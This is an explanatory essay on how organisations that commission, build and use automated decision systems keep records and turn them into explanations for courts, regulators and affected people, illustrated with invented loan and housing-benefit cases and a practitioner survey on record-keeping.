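# Oversight of AI systems across designers, developers, deployers, users and overseers: how internal records become explanations for outsiders

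## The people who oversee an AI system, and the records and explanations they work with

Overseeing an AI system means checking how people commissioned, built and used it, and getting an explanation from them when a decision looks wrong. The organisations concerned do some of this work themselves, and outsiders such as regulators and courts do the rest. All of it depends on records, and usually no single party holds all of them.

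When several parties contribute to an AI-assisted decision, an honest explanation from any one of them may be incomplete. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), the report of a Singapore meeting of regulators, practitioners and academics, describes a woman, Alice, who applies for a bank loan, supplies everything the bank asks for, and is rejected without a reason. Suppose that the bank bought its scoring model from a software firm, and that a loan officer ran it. The software firm knows what data it trained the model on and how often the model errs, but has never heard of Alice. The bank knows why it wanted a model and where it set the cut-off score. The loan officer knows that Alice mentioned a new job, which the form had no field for.

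### Roles

The *designer* decides what the system is for and sets its specification. Managers who commission a system count as designers, because a manager who wants a model to screen out likely defaulters has already decided much of what it will do. The *developer* builds the model or the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it into use under its own authority, here the bank. The *user*, such as the loan officer, operates the system or acts on its output. The *overseer* checks the others, either from inside the organisation (a compliance team, an internal auditor) or from outside it (a regulator, a court, an independent investigator). Alice, who bears the consequences of the decision but does not use the system, is the *affected person*.

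One organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank that builds its own model is designer, developer and deployer, and its compliance team is also an overseer. The names for the roles vary between papers and between laws. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, refer to managers, developers and users. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list designers, service providers, operators and procurers. Chen's "users" are people who interact with the finished product, including Alice. In the EU's AI Act, the developer is usually called the "provider".

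*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that employees such as the loan officer often keep final responsibility for a decision although they had no say in whether to adopt the system. Their employers expect them to decide faster than before while also checking the suggestions of an algorithm they may only partly understand. The paper argues that people can bear responsibility only if they have the skill and knowledge to question the system's output. By that test, loan officers cannot bear responsibility for these decisions if their bank trains them only to click "confirm".

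### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an *actor* owes an *account* to a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good in an institution. Either party can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The obligation can be formal or informal, as in a voluntary audit.

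For Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of consequences. A forum that approves of what it hears may impose none, and the relationship still counts as accountability because the actor knew it could have faced them. The forum itself need not have the power to punish. Many ombudsmen can only expose bad management and suggest improvements, leaving it to parliament to apply pressure.

Publication alone does not meet this definition. If the bank posts a description of its model on its website, nobody in particular has to read it, and nobody can make the bank answer a follow-up question. Bovens does not count such openness as accountability, but he treats it as a very important prerequisite because it gives forums material to work with.

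He distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability according to the forum. Applied to Alice's loan, they might come out as follows.

| Kind of accountability | Typical forums | What the forum might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, voters, the media | Should banks screen applicants in this way at all? |
| Legal | Courts | Did the bank breach a legal duty to Alice? |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, regulators, ombudsmen | Do the bank's controls meet the prescribed norms across all its loans? |
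| Professional | Peers, professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Did the people who built and tested the model do competent work? |
| Social | Clients, interest groups, charities, the wider public | Why her, and does the same thing happen to people like her? |

An actor that answers to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. A court that hears Alice's claim needs the particulars, such as the data the bank held on her and the cut-off on the day. A regulator needs error rates over thousands of applicants and may have little interest in her individual case. Alice wants to know, in ordinary language, what she can contest or change. Giving all of them the same enormous file would serve none of them well. Cobbe and colleagues warn that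 too much information, or information in the wrong form, can obscure a process about as effectively as secrecy.

An actor that tailors its explanations to different audiences may end up giving incompatible accounts. The obvious safeguard is to draw every account from the same records, so that an overseer can compare them.

Bovens developed his model with public officials in mind. Cobbe and colleagues also apply it to automated decisions in private firms, and it mostly carries over. It fits the affected person least well. Alice can ask the bank anything, but she is a forum in the full sense only if the bank faces consequences for answering badly. Bovens has the same doubt about clients and interest groups in general, who often lack any power to judge or sanction. Alice is also at the end of a chain of information. In Chen's scheme, developers owe information to deployers and regulators, and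 deployers owe it to the people who deal with the product, so the bank can pass on to Alice only what the software firm gave it or what the bank found out for itself.

### Explaining the model and explaining the decision

Several words for openness sound interchangeable and are not.

*Transparency* means that information about a system is available. For example, the bank states on its website that a model helps decide on loans, and where the model's data come from. *Auditability* means that someone independent can assess the system against a standard fixed in advance. An auditor can obtain the bank's documentation and logs and test whether its refusals discriminate by sex, even if the public never sees those records. *Reviewability* means that a decision process has records that let others check both single decisions and the process as a whole. A reviewer can trace Alice's refusal from the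 officer's click back to the meeting where the bank chose its cut-off.

A *model explanation* is an account of how a model turned certain inputs into an output. For example, it might be that Alice's low income lowered her score more than anything else. A *process explanation* is an account of how the decision came about, including the purpose, data, people and rules around the model. In Alice's case, it might be that the bank bought the model to reduce its losses, fed it an income figure from an old database, raised the cut-off after a bad year, and gave its officers no way to override a refusal.

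Auditability and reviewability overlap heavily, and Verma and colleagues merge them. One reason to keep them separate is that an audit needs a standard to measure against, while a reviewer may only want to find out what happened to Alice.

The distinction between model explanation and process explanation matters more. Researchers have worked hard on model explanations, which can be global (how the model behaves over a whole dataset) or local (how it behaved in one case). Chen gives good reasons for wanting local explanations. Alice could see which factors counted against her, ask for a human review or improve her next application, and developers could find errors and biases. Cobbe and colleagues accept that model explanations help with some tasks, such as engineering, but object that the problem with a decision often starts outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions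 they made when they set it up.

In Alice's case, where the income figure was old, a perfectly faithful model explanation would report that low income lowered her score. If it also includes the figure, she may notice the mistake. But she still won't learn from it why the bank relied on an out-of-date database, or how many other applicants it refused because of out-of-date data. Cobbe and colleagues also object that a model explanation leaves the affected person to understand and challenge a system that she probably had no real choice about. That seems a good reason to supplement model explanations rather than withhold them.

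Chen uses "explainability" for the reasoning behind a system's outcomes, while Verma and colleagues extend it to technical and decision-making processes. An organisation that promises explainability may therefore mean either.

### Kinds of record

A process explanation can be no better than the records behind it. A *log* is a record that the system writes automatically while it runs. In Alice's case, it contains her inputs, her score, the time and the version of the model. People write other records about the system, such as specifications, board minutes, contracts with suppliers, consultants' reports and the results of tests before launch. The log can establish that the model gave Alice 540 points and that the officer confirmed the refusal at 10.42, but an overseer needs the minutes of the meeting, if there are any, to find out why the bank set the cut-off at 560.

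The people responsible for an AI system often keep no record of its organisational side. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *unwitting opacity* for cases in which those people did not think to keep one. The overseer is then no better off than if the information had been hidden deliberately.

It also matters whether a record describes what should happen or what did. Specifications, manuals and workflow charts describe what should happen. Logs, minutes and test reports describe what did, or at least what somebody or something recorded at the time. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of "what actually occurs" when people use a system, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. Suppose the bank's manual requires officers to read the whole file before they confirm a refusal, and the logs show officers confirming refusals within four seconds. The manual is then no evidence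 of human review. (Four minutes would not prove that anybody read the file, of course. A log of clicks is a record of clicks.)

Cobbe and colleagues note that incomplete records may also mislead investigators about where a problem lies. If the software firm documented its work carefully and the bank did not, an investigator will find mostly the software firm's mistakes.

### The problem of many hands

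Political theorists described this kind of difficulty long before machine learning. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) returns to the *problem of many hands*, a subject he had written about in 1980. He argues that so many individuals contribute in so many ways to what an organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible. Explanations are hard to obtain for a similar reason, since each contributor may have seen too little to explain the whole outcome and may have no duty to try. For example, the bank owes Alice an answer but may not understand the score, while the software firm that could explain how the model works may owe her nothing.

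Time makes it worse. Bovens observes that people join committees, follow habits whose origin nobody remembers, add rules of their own and leave before the results appear, so that an organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four ways for a forum to cope:

- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which spares it the search for individuals.
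- It can call in the person at the top, who answers for everybody below.
- It can pick any member and make that member answer for all, which Bovens considers appropriate only in special circumstances, for example with small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
- It can judge each person on his or her own contribution, which he finds morally the most adequate.

Judging each contribution also requires the most from the records, because the forum has to establish who did what. All four approaches assume a single organisation, whereas two were involved in Alice's refusal.

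Thompson proposes naming specific people as overseers in advance and making them answerable for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it, or recommending changes, where necessary. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. He wants overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly colleagues.

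Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When a mishap is the work of many hands, she wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because its most visible and immediate causes are often not where people made the decisions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the four levels at which she saw this happening. Companies produce software, but no one person is responsible for all the development decisions. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules and often add modules written by outsiders. The finished system depends on other software, which may be unreliable. It also depends on hardware, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

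Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning involves more people at every stage. One group frames the problem and chooses the data. Another picks a type of model, trains many versions and keeps the one that does best on a measure it chose. A third monitors the model after release. Bias can enter with the dataset and grow during model selection. Builders also usually adapt a general-purpose model trained by a large company, itself the work of many people, to a narrower purpose. If the model then causes harm, the blame may lie with its creator, who left the intended use vague, or with the firm that put it to an unsuitable use.

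Cooper and colleagues connect this to Bovens by asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and they find that the problem of many hands makes each part harder to answer. "To whom" is the least obvious part. Suppose the scoring model makes more errors for one group of applicants, which includes Alice. Everyone in the group faced a higher risk, but only some of them lost a loan. Whether the bank owes an account to Alice or to the whole group depends partly on whether the risk arose in the training data or in the bank's own choices, and an outside forum will struggle to find that out without help. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing harms back through reused models, which is plausible for components whose makers documented them but optimistic for others.

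## The reviewability framework: what to record at each stage so that others can check a decision

An investigator can trace a harm back through several organisations only if each kept useful records at the time. Cobbe and colleagues propose a method for deciding what to record. They divide the life of an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps. At each step, the people responsible consider who may later have to account for it, to whom, and what that person or body would need to know. They designed the method for decisions that a machine-learning model makes or informs, though they expect it to work for algorithmic systems in general.

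### The source in English administrative law

The idea comes from English administrative law, the rules on how public authorities must make decisions. Someone who objects to such a decision can ask a senior court to examine it, a process called judicial review. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, the court considers only whether the authority made the decision properly, not whether the decision was right.

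The authority must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and the information it relies on must be factually correct. The official whom the law names as decision-maker may take advice but may not delegate the whole decision. Nobody may decide with even the appearance of bias. There is no general duty to give reasons, though failing to give them for a serious decision is sometimes unlawful. Reasons can help a court see how an official approached the question, but the court mostly examines the process itself.

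Cobbe and colleagues see this as a body of law that developed to deal with the opacity of human decisions. Judges cannot observe an official's thinking, so they look at the material the official had when deciding. They could treat a model in much the same way, by examining the factors the developer selected, the training data, the data the authority entered in the particular case, and the output an official relied on. Most of this requires no understanding of the model's inner workings, but it could still expose a serious problem, such as the developer using a factor that should not bear on the decision as a proxy for one that should.

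The framework borrows from public law only the practice of looking at the whole process, and does not extend public-law standards to private firms. A reviewer can check that process against whatever standard applies, whether a statute, a company policy or a technical specification.

### Four stages and twelve steps

The managers in this framework act as designers while they commission a system, and on behalf of the deployer once it is running.

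| Stage | Step | Who mainly keeps the record | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition | Designer | Aim, scope and justification of the system; the process it will replace; board minutes and consultants' reports |
| | Impact assessment | Designer | Risks, who assessed them, advice taken, remedies, plans for reassessment |
| | Procurement | Designer | Tender documents, contracts, specifications, acceptance criteria, rights to audit the supplier |
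| Model building | Data collection | Developer, or a separate data collector | Origin of the data, how somebody chose them, alternatives rejected |
| | Pre-processing | Developer | Treatment of missing values, labels, choice of input factors and proxies |
| | Training | Developer | Selection of training data, methods tried and dropped, settings |
| | Testing | Developer | Results on accuracy, safety, fairness and security; how the developer defined success |
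| Decision-making | Deployment | Deployer and developer | Operating procedures, staff training, data pipelines, maintenance, protection of the records |
| | Use | User, with automatic logs | Inputs, outputs, times, versions, what the user saw and did |
| | Consequences | Deployer | How the affected person heard, what happened next, quality checks, patterns across past decisions |
| Investigation | Audit | Deployer and overseers | Reason for the audit, method, findings, remedies |
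| | Disclosure | Deployer | What went to whom, when, in what form and on what legal basis |

Managers should also approve the developers' choices during model building and document their approval. People need not take the steps in order, and for some systems they skip a few. At every stage they can set limits on the system, record what happens, check it against the limits and revise the process.

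Most earlier descriptions of machine learning as a series of steps start with the data or the design and stop once the model is running. Cobbe and colleagues add commissioning at the start and investigation at the end. If a council commissions a system to catch fraud when its main problem is slow paperwork, the data team's records won't show the mistake, because the council made it before the team began work. Some records of the commissioning stage are compulsory. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires an impact assessment when decisions that significantly affect people are based on an extensive evaluation of them, which covers many automated decisions.

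Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. Before buying a system, a deployer that wants to answer such questions needs to negotiate a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

Some of the most important choices in model building look like technicalities. For example, a developer predicting whether students will succeed may use their grades as a proxy for success. To challenge this choice later, an overseer needs to know that the developer made it and why.

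Developers also need to record which kind of fairness they tested, because a model can pass one fairness test and fail another. Critics accused an American model that predicted reoffending of racial bias, because among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The model's developers called it fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model cannot be fair in both senses at once. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group, the model labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. In the first group it labels 50 people high-risk, including 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend (40%). In the second it labels 20 people high-risk, including 8 of the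 80 who do not reoffend (10%).

### What is worth keeping

The framework does not require organisations to record everything. Cobbe and colleagues give four tests for useful information:

- It is *relevant* to the accounts that somebody is likely to owe.
- It is *accurate*, by which they mean correct, complete and representative.
- It is *proportionate*, with as much detail as the forum is likely to need.
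- It is *comprehensible* to that forum.

The tests can pull against each other. A complete log of every calculation may be accurate and still useless to a judge.

They also distinguish six reasons why outsiders may be unable to follow a decision. A company may conceal the details for commercial reasons (intentional opacity). The reader may lack the technical knowledge (illiterate opacity), or the model's mathematics may not correspond to the way people reason (intrinsic opacity). An organisation may present information inaccessibly, either on purpose (strategic opacity) or through carelessness (inadvertent opacity). They add unwitting opacity, which arises when people never thought to write down how they chose a threshold.

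Research on explaining models mostly addresses illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Cobbe and colleagues claim that systematic records could substantially reduce intentional and unwitting opacity, and suspect that the focus on models has made unwitting opacity worse. Unwitting opacity is also the hardest kind to repair afterwards. A court can order a company to hand over documents it concealed, but that doesn't help if nobody took minutes.

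### Datasheets, model cards, factsheets and decision provenance

Developers can use existing forms for some of this. A *datasheet*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes a dataset under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet may need two authors, because the people who collected the data often cannot complete the later headings when another team will clean the data and decide how to use them.

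A *model card* describes a trained model's intended use, its performance and the data used to measure it, the groups and conditions its developers considered, and their warnings. A *FactSheet* is a supplier's declaration about a model it offers as a service. It gives test results to customers who will never see the model itself.

Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets describe a component, usually before anyone has applied it to a real case. *Decision provenance* means tracing data through connected systems. It could show, for example, that an income figure left a tax file in January, passed through a council's database and reached a model in September. Cobbe and colleagues think it could help with a weakness of their own framework, whose records may miss how one decision process interacts with others. With all four tools, an organisation would still need meeting minutes to show why it wanted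 the model, and notes to show what its staff did with the output.

### From records to explanations

In the disclosure step, an organisation turns its records into an explanation by collecting what the earlier steps produced, selecting what the forum needs and presenting it so that the forum can question it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording the disclosure too, because otherwise the organisation may be unable to show later that it told a regulator and a claimant the same thing. They add that many organisations seem ill-prepared for this work.

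*Explaining decisions made with AI* gives organisations practical advice on what to tell the people affected. It comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. It describes six types of explanation, which draw on the twelve steps roughly as follows.

| Type of explanation | What it covers | Steps that supply it |
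|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Training, testing, use |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Problem definition, procurement, deployment |
| Data | Which data went into the decision, and how | Data collection, pre-processing, use |
| Fairness | What people did to prevent bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment | Impact assessment, pre-processing, testing, consequences |
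| Safety and performance | What people did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Procurement, testing, deployment, audit |
| Impact | How people considered and monitored effects on the person and on society | Impact assessment, consequences, audit |

Each type of explanation needs records from several steps, and so quite possibly from several organisations. The ICO's *Task 3*, a chapter for technical teams, points out that working out the rationale also produces information for the fairness and the safety and performance explanations. Where a person made the final judgement with a model's help, the explanation should also cover how and why that person reached it, according to the Alan Turing Institute, but automatic logs rarely contain this information.

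The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code, so it has no legal force of its own. The guidance appeared in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*), and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that the Act made it easier for organisations to take wholly automated decisions with legal or significant effects. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. The ICO has published draft guidance on them and is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described as forthcoming on 9 November 2026. The six types are a sensible checklist for now, but organisations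 should expect them to change.

### An invented example: the housing-benefit claim

In an invented case, a council buys a model to choose which housing-benefit claims its staff should check. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the council checks every claim that scores 0.70 or more. On 14 September, Daniel's claim scores 0.74. A benefits officer, Ms Carr, sees the flag and suspends his payments. Five weeks later she looks at his payslips and finds nothing wrong with the claim.

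The model compares the income on the claim form with the income in a file that the council should refresh every month. The refresh failed in February and nobody noticed, so the file dates from 12 January and is eight months old. It still contains the salary from a job Daniel has since lost. With his current income, the claim would have scored 0.41.

Suppose the council also has an excellent tool for explaining the model, and it shows that the gap between declared and recorded income added 0.33 to the score, more than any other factor. This is correct, and anyone can check that subtracting 0.33 from the score of 0.74 leaves 0.41. But the explanation omits the age of the file, because the model has no input for it. Most people would conclude that Daniel had misstated his income. The supplier's model card wouldn't help either, because the supplier tested the model on fresh data, on which it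 works well.

Finding the fault requires comparing three records. The contract (from procurement) requires income data no more than 31 days old. The log (from use) contains the income figure and the date of the income file. The council's IT system (from deployment) holds months of unread alerts about the failed refresh. The benefits team has never seen the contract, the supplier has never seen the alerts, and the IT staff don't know about Daniel's case. If the log had contained the income figure without the file's date, a reviewer would have seen a plausible salary and had no reason to doubt it.

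The council now owes explanations to several forums. It might write to Daniel:

> We suspended your housing benefit on 14 September because of our mistake. You gave us the right income. Our software compared it with an old file that still listed your previous salary, and the difference led us to check your claim. We should have looked at your payslips before we stopped paying you. We have now sent you the £640 we owed you. If the delay cost you anything else, or you would like someone to look at the decision again, you can call Ruth Bell, who leads our reviews team and did not work on your claim.

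An auditor wants to know how far the problem spread and whether the council has fixed it:

> Between 12 February and 19 October the council scored 6,200 claims against income data that the monthly refresh should have replaced. It flagged 910 of them. We rescored all 6,200 with income data from the date of each claim. Of the 910 flagged claims, 640 still reached 0.70 and 270 did not. Another 85 claims that the council had not flagged also reached 0.70. Officers had suspended payments in 190 of the 270 cases. The contract limits income data to 31 days, but the council's acceptance test did not cover the age of the data, and nobody had the job of reading the refresh alerts. The head of benefits took on that job on 26 October, and the software no longer scores claims against a file older than 31 days. We have not yet checked whether the errors fell more heavily on any group.

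A court that reviews the suspension needs to know who decided, under what authority and on what information:

> On 14 September at 10.20 the model scored the claim at 0.74. The threshold was 0.70, which the head of benefits had approved on 3 March 2025. At 10.31 Ms Carr, who had authority to suspend payments, suspended them. The record in front of her gave the claimant's income as £2,300 a month and was dated 12 January. His payslips, which put his income at £1,450, were already in the case file. According to the log, she first opened them on 19 October. Her note of 14 September reads "income discrepancy", and the council has no other record of her reasons. The council accepts that the recorded income was out of date when she relied on it. We attach the log, the note, the approval and the officers' manual.

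The three accounts differ in what they include, but in each one the income file was old and the council was at fault. An overseer could check all three against the same log.

The letter to Daniel combines the ICO's rationale, data and responsibility explanations. The ICO has suggested that organisations will usually want to prioritise rationale and responsibility. If the council had included only those two, it could have told Daniel about the income gap and given him a telephone number without mentioning the age of the file.

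### Objections

Recording costs money and can do harm. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that storage needs can be vast and that reviewers may have too much material to work through. Detailed records about vulnerable people could leak or attract the interest of the police and surveillance agencies. They propose collecting only relevant and proportionate information, encrypting it, restricting access, and recording who looks at it.

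That answer works in Daniel's case. Saving the date of the income file takes almost no effort and reveals nothing new about him, whereas attaching his payslips to every score would create a second store of sensitive documents. The answer works less well in general, because an organisation has to judge what is relevant before it knows what will go wrong. For example, if the council had worried about the age of its income file, it would probably have fixed the refresh.

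Good records also don't give anyone the power to act on them. Daniel could have the complete file and still be unable to change anything without the backing of a court or an ombudsman. Cobbe and colleagues concede that transparency only goes so far without real mechanisms of control, and that their framework provides no information about business models or the power organisations gain by automating decisions. They claim only that it gives regulators and courts better material to work with. That seems right, but it means the same records could be very useful in one country and of little use in another.

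Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that when systems explain each decision after making it, those explanations may shift blame away from the companies that build the systems.

People may place some of the blame on the algorithm. Following the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, Lima and colleagues hold that we blame people for the reasons on which they act, so a system that appears to offer reasons starts to seem blameworthy. Earlier experiments found that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms' decisions come with explanations. Lima and colleagues infer from research on human psychology that explanations increase this blame, but they did not test it.

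Blame may also fall on the affected person. Explaining what an applicant could have done differently suggests that the applicant was in control, even when the advice is useless, such as telling somebody with no assets that a loan requires more collateral. Users can also be blamed because they are closest to the harmful decision. A company that wanted to escape responsibility could encourage this by choosing which explanations to provide.

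Daniel's case supports the worry about affected people. A typical explanation of this kind would be that the council would not have flagged his claim if his declared income had matched its records. That is true, but it makes the council's error look like his. Similarly, a reviewer who looked only at the log might blame Ms Carr, who did make a mistake, and overlook the people who ignored the alerts.

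Lima and colleagues build their remedy on the reviewability framework. During commissioning, designers should ask whether the system needs after-the-fact explanations at all, and should prefer models that people can understand directly. Developers should test explanations on users and affected people before release. The law should fix in advance who is responsible for what, since companies are unlikely to accept responsibility voluntarily. Most of this is compatible with what Cobbe and colleagues propose. The preference for simpler models would not have helped Daniel, though, because a scoring table that Ms Carr could work out by hand would have contained the same old salary.

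### Record sufficiency

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to future guidance. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, addresses one part of that task, the record of a single decision. It focuses on the moment when somebody settles a matter open to dispute, for example by accepting a label for a data item after its labellers disagreed. Organisations tend to keep the evidence and the result but lose the step between them, so later readers take "accepted" to mean "true".

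Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it (or see why nobody can), and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions. The flag on Daniel's claim arguably needs no such record, because checking that 0.74 is above 0.70 involves no judgment. Ms Carr's decision to suspend his payments does need one, and she might have answered the questions like this.

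| Question | Possible answer on 14 September |
|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | The model flagged the claim for a check of income |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The form gives £1,450 a month and the income file gives £2,300 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The form and the income file of 12 January; I did not open the payslips |
| Who decided? | Ms Carr, benefits officer |
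| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The manual allows suspension where income is in serious doubt; the two figures differ by £850 |
| What is the result, and how long does it hold? | Payments suspended until the check ends |
| What does the result not establish? | That the claimant misstated his income |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The income file is up to date |
| Can somebody repeat the decision? | The score, yes; my judgement that the doubt was serious, no |
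| Where and on what grounds can somebody challenge it? | The reviews team, with evidence of current income |

If an officer had to write down that she had not opened the payslips, and that everything depended on the file being up to date, she might well have checked. She might also have pasted in a standard phrase. To address this, Brandes separates four properties of a record.

*Conformance* is what software can check from the record alone, such as whether the fields are filled in and the dates are in a possible order. *Adequacy* means the answers are specific enough for a reader to use. *Fidelity* means what the record says about the decision is true. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes may still be wrong.

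Ms Carr's note, "income discrepancy", would pass a check for empty fields, but it is not adequate because it would fit hundreds of other claims. If she had written that she had compared the payslips, the note would have been more adequate but false, and a reviewer could have discovered this only from the log. If she had answered all ten questions truthfully and suspended the payments anyway, the decision would still have been bad, but the record would have been sufficient and her reviewer could have found the error in a few minutes.

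Brandes tested the idea mainly on synthetic records, using his own format. The format's built-in validation accepted a record with all 19 fields that answer the ten questions left empty. He then planted one defect in each of 164 records. The built-in validation caught 51, all of which lacked a required section, and three further checks caught the rest. Brandes acknowledges that this is weak evidence about real records, since he designed both the defects and the checks.

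Two other records he constructed are more informative, and both passed every software check. In the first, he rewrote a split vote as a unanimous one, which even a careful reader could not have detected from the record. The second truthfully recorded that a system had applied a rule to a change made before a clinical trial began, although the rule was about changes made after that point. A careful reader could notice this mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence.

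Brandes expects the decision-maker to write the record when making the decision, because readers cannot distinguish a later record from a rationalisation. He cites American law, where the Supreme Court restated in 2020 that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The reviewability framework mostly relies on somebody collecting material from several stages when a question comes up. The council would need both kinds of record, because Ms Carr could have written down her reasons on the day but could not have known about the 269 other claims that the model had wrongly flagged, or about the unread alerts.

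Nobody has yet tested whether people who read sufficient records explain or challenge decisions better. No format can guarantee fidelity, and staff sometimes alter records. Brandes proposes comparing the record with the items it cites, or with a second record that the decision-maker does not control. For Ms Carr's decision, the second record could be the supplier's log of the scores and the dates of the data, if the council's contract gives a reviewer the right to see it.

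## A survey of 100 practitioners: what keeping records for outsiders does inside an organisation

The reviewability framework sets out what organisations ought to record. Two of its three authors later worked on a study of what organisations do record and how their staff react. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. The researchers first recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems could take the full survey, until 100 had done so. The 100 came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts. Most had five years' experience or less.

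### What organisations record, and why

According to the respondents, 87% of their organisations record information about their systems automatically, and 47% keep some records by hand. The manual records often cover how people designed the system and later changed it, which logs rarely capture. Respondents could choose several reasons for keeping records.

| Reason for keeping records | Share of respondents |
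|---|---|
| To monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| To check that the system works correctly, or to find faults | 65% |
| To provide support | 53% |
| To check that people use the system appropriately | 51% |
| To monitor or improve the performance of staff | 47% |
| To comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

Organisations mostly decide for themselves which records to keep. Although 58% had sought advice from outsiders such as regulators, industry bodies or consultants, only 16% said outsiders had the main say.

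In-house staff helped design the system in 65% of cases, contractors or consultants in 41%, and firms hired to build a custom system in 32%. Commercial products were involved in 30% of cases and open-source software in 17%. These shares add up to 185%, so many systems must have had more than one kind of contributor. An organisation with excellent logs may therefore have no record of the choices a contractor made.

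While 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, only 9% said it did so for other people affected by the system's outcomes. The two categories overlap, since a customer can count as a user. Recording less is good for privacy, but the low figure suggests that many organisations would struggle to reconstruct what happened to someone like Alice, who never used the system.

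### Accountability capture

In 1993 Philip Agre used the word *capture* for reorganising work so that computers can track it. A computer can only track an activity that comes in distinct units, so people may have to change an activity that doesn't. Chappidi and colleagues use *accountability capture* for the same process and its effects when records are kept because somebody may have to give an account.

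They illustrate it with an employer that monitors whether staff come to the office. Suppose the employer wants an algorithm to issue warnings, and its lawyers want evidence to justify any dismissal. Agre's five phases might then go like this:

1. *Analysis.* The employer breaks the activity into units that a computer can represent. "Working in the office" becomes "entering the building".
2. *Articulation.* It makes rules for combining the units, which Agre called grammars of action. A certain number of entries in a certain number of days counts as good attendance.
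3. *Imposition.* It gets people to act in line with the rules. It puts a clause about monitoring into employment contracts and makes everyone tap a card at the door.
4. *Instrumentation.* It sets up the equipment and procedures that collect the data, and staff start to adjust their behaviour to them.
5. *Elaboration.* It stores and analyses the records, combines them with others, and revises the rules.

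Some employees adjust by tapping in, staying briefly and leaving, a practice known as coffee badging. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which may require recording departures as well. Like the log of clicks at Alice's bank, card-tap records could be accurate and still prove little about the work.

The employer may also have to document the algorithm, including the threshold for a warning. An employee can use that document to contest an unfair warning, or to work out the minimum attendance needed to avoid one. Chappidi and colleagues treat both uses as effects of the same record-keeping. The employer still should not hide the threshold, because then nobody could check whether the employer applied it consistently.

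### How staff reacted

Of the 100 practitioners surveyed, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 thought the change was for the better. They mentioned improved compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing. Some respondents (22%) said that employees had changed their behaviour, often by taking more care over documentation.

23 respondents said that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it, and 16% said that their organisation had to record things it would rather not. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Some employees evaded record-keeping for more ordinary reasons, such as finding the technology difficult.

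In the most worrying report, people were "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" and reversing the changes after the audit. (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the targets an employer uses to judge their work.) An auditor could have caught this with a history of edits, or with the kind of independent second record that Brandes proposes.

Nearly half of the organisations used records to monitor staff, which gives staff a reason to falsify them. Chappidi and colleagues did not test whether monitoring leads to more falsification, but an outside overseer should probably ask whether the pay or job of anyone who keeps a record depends on what it contains.

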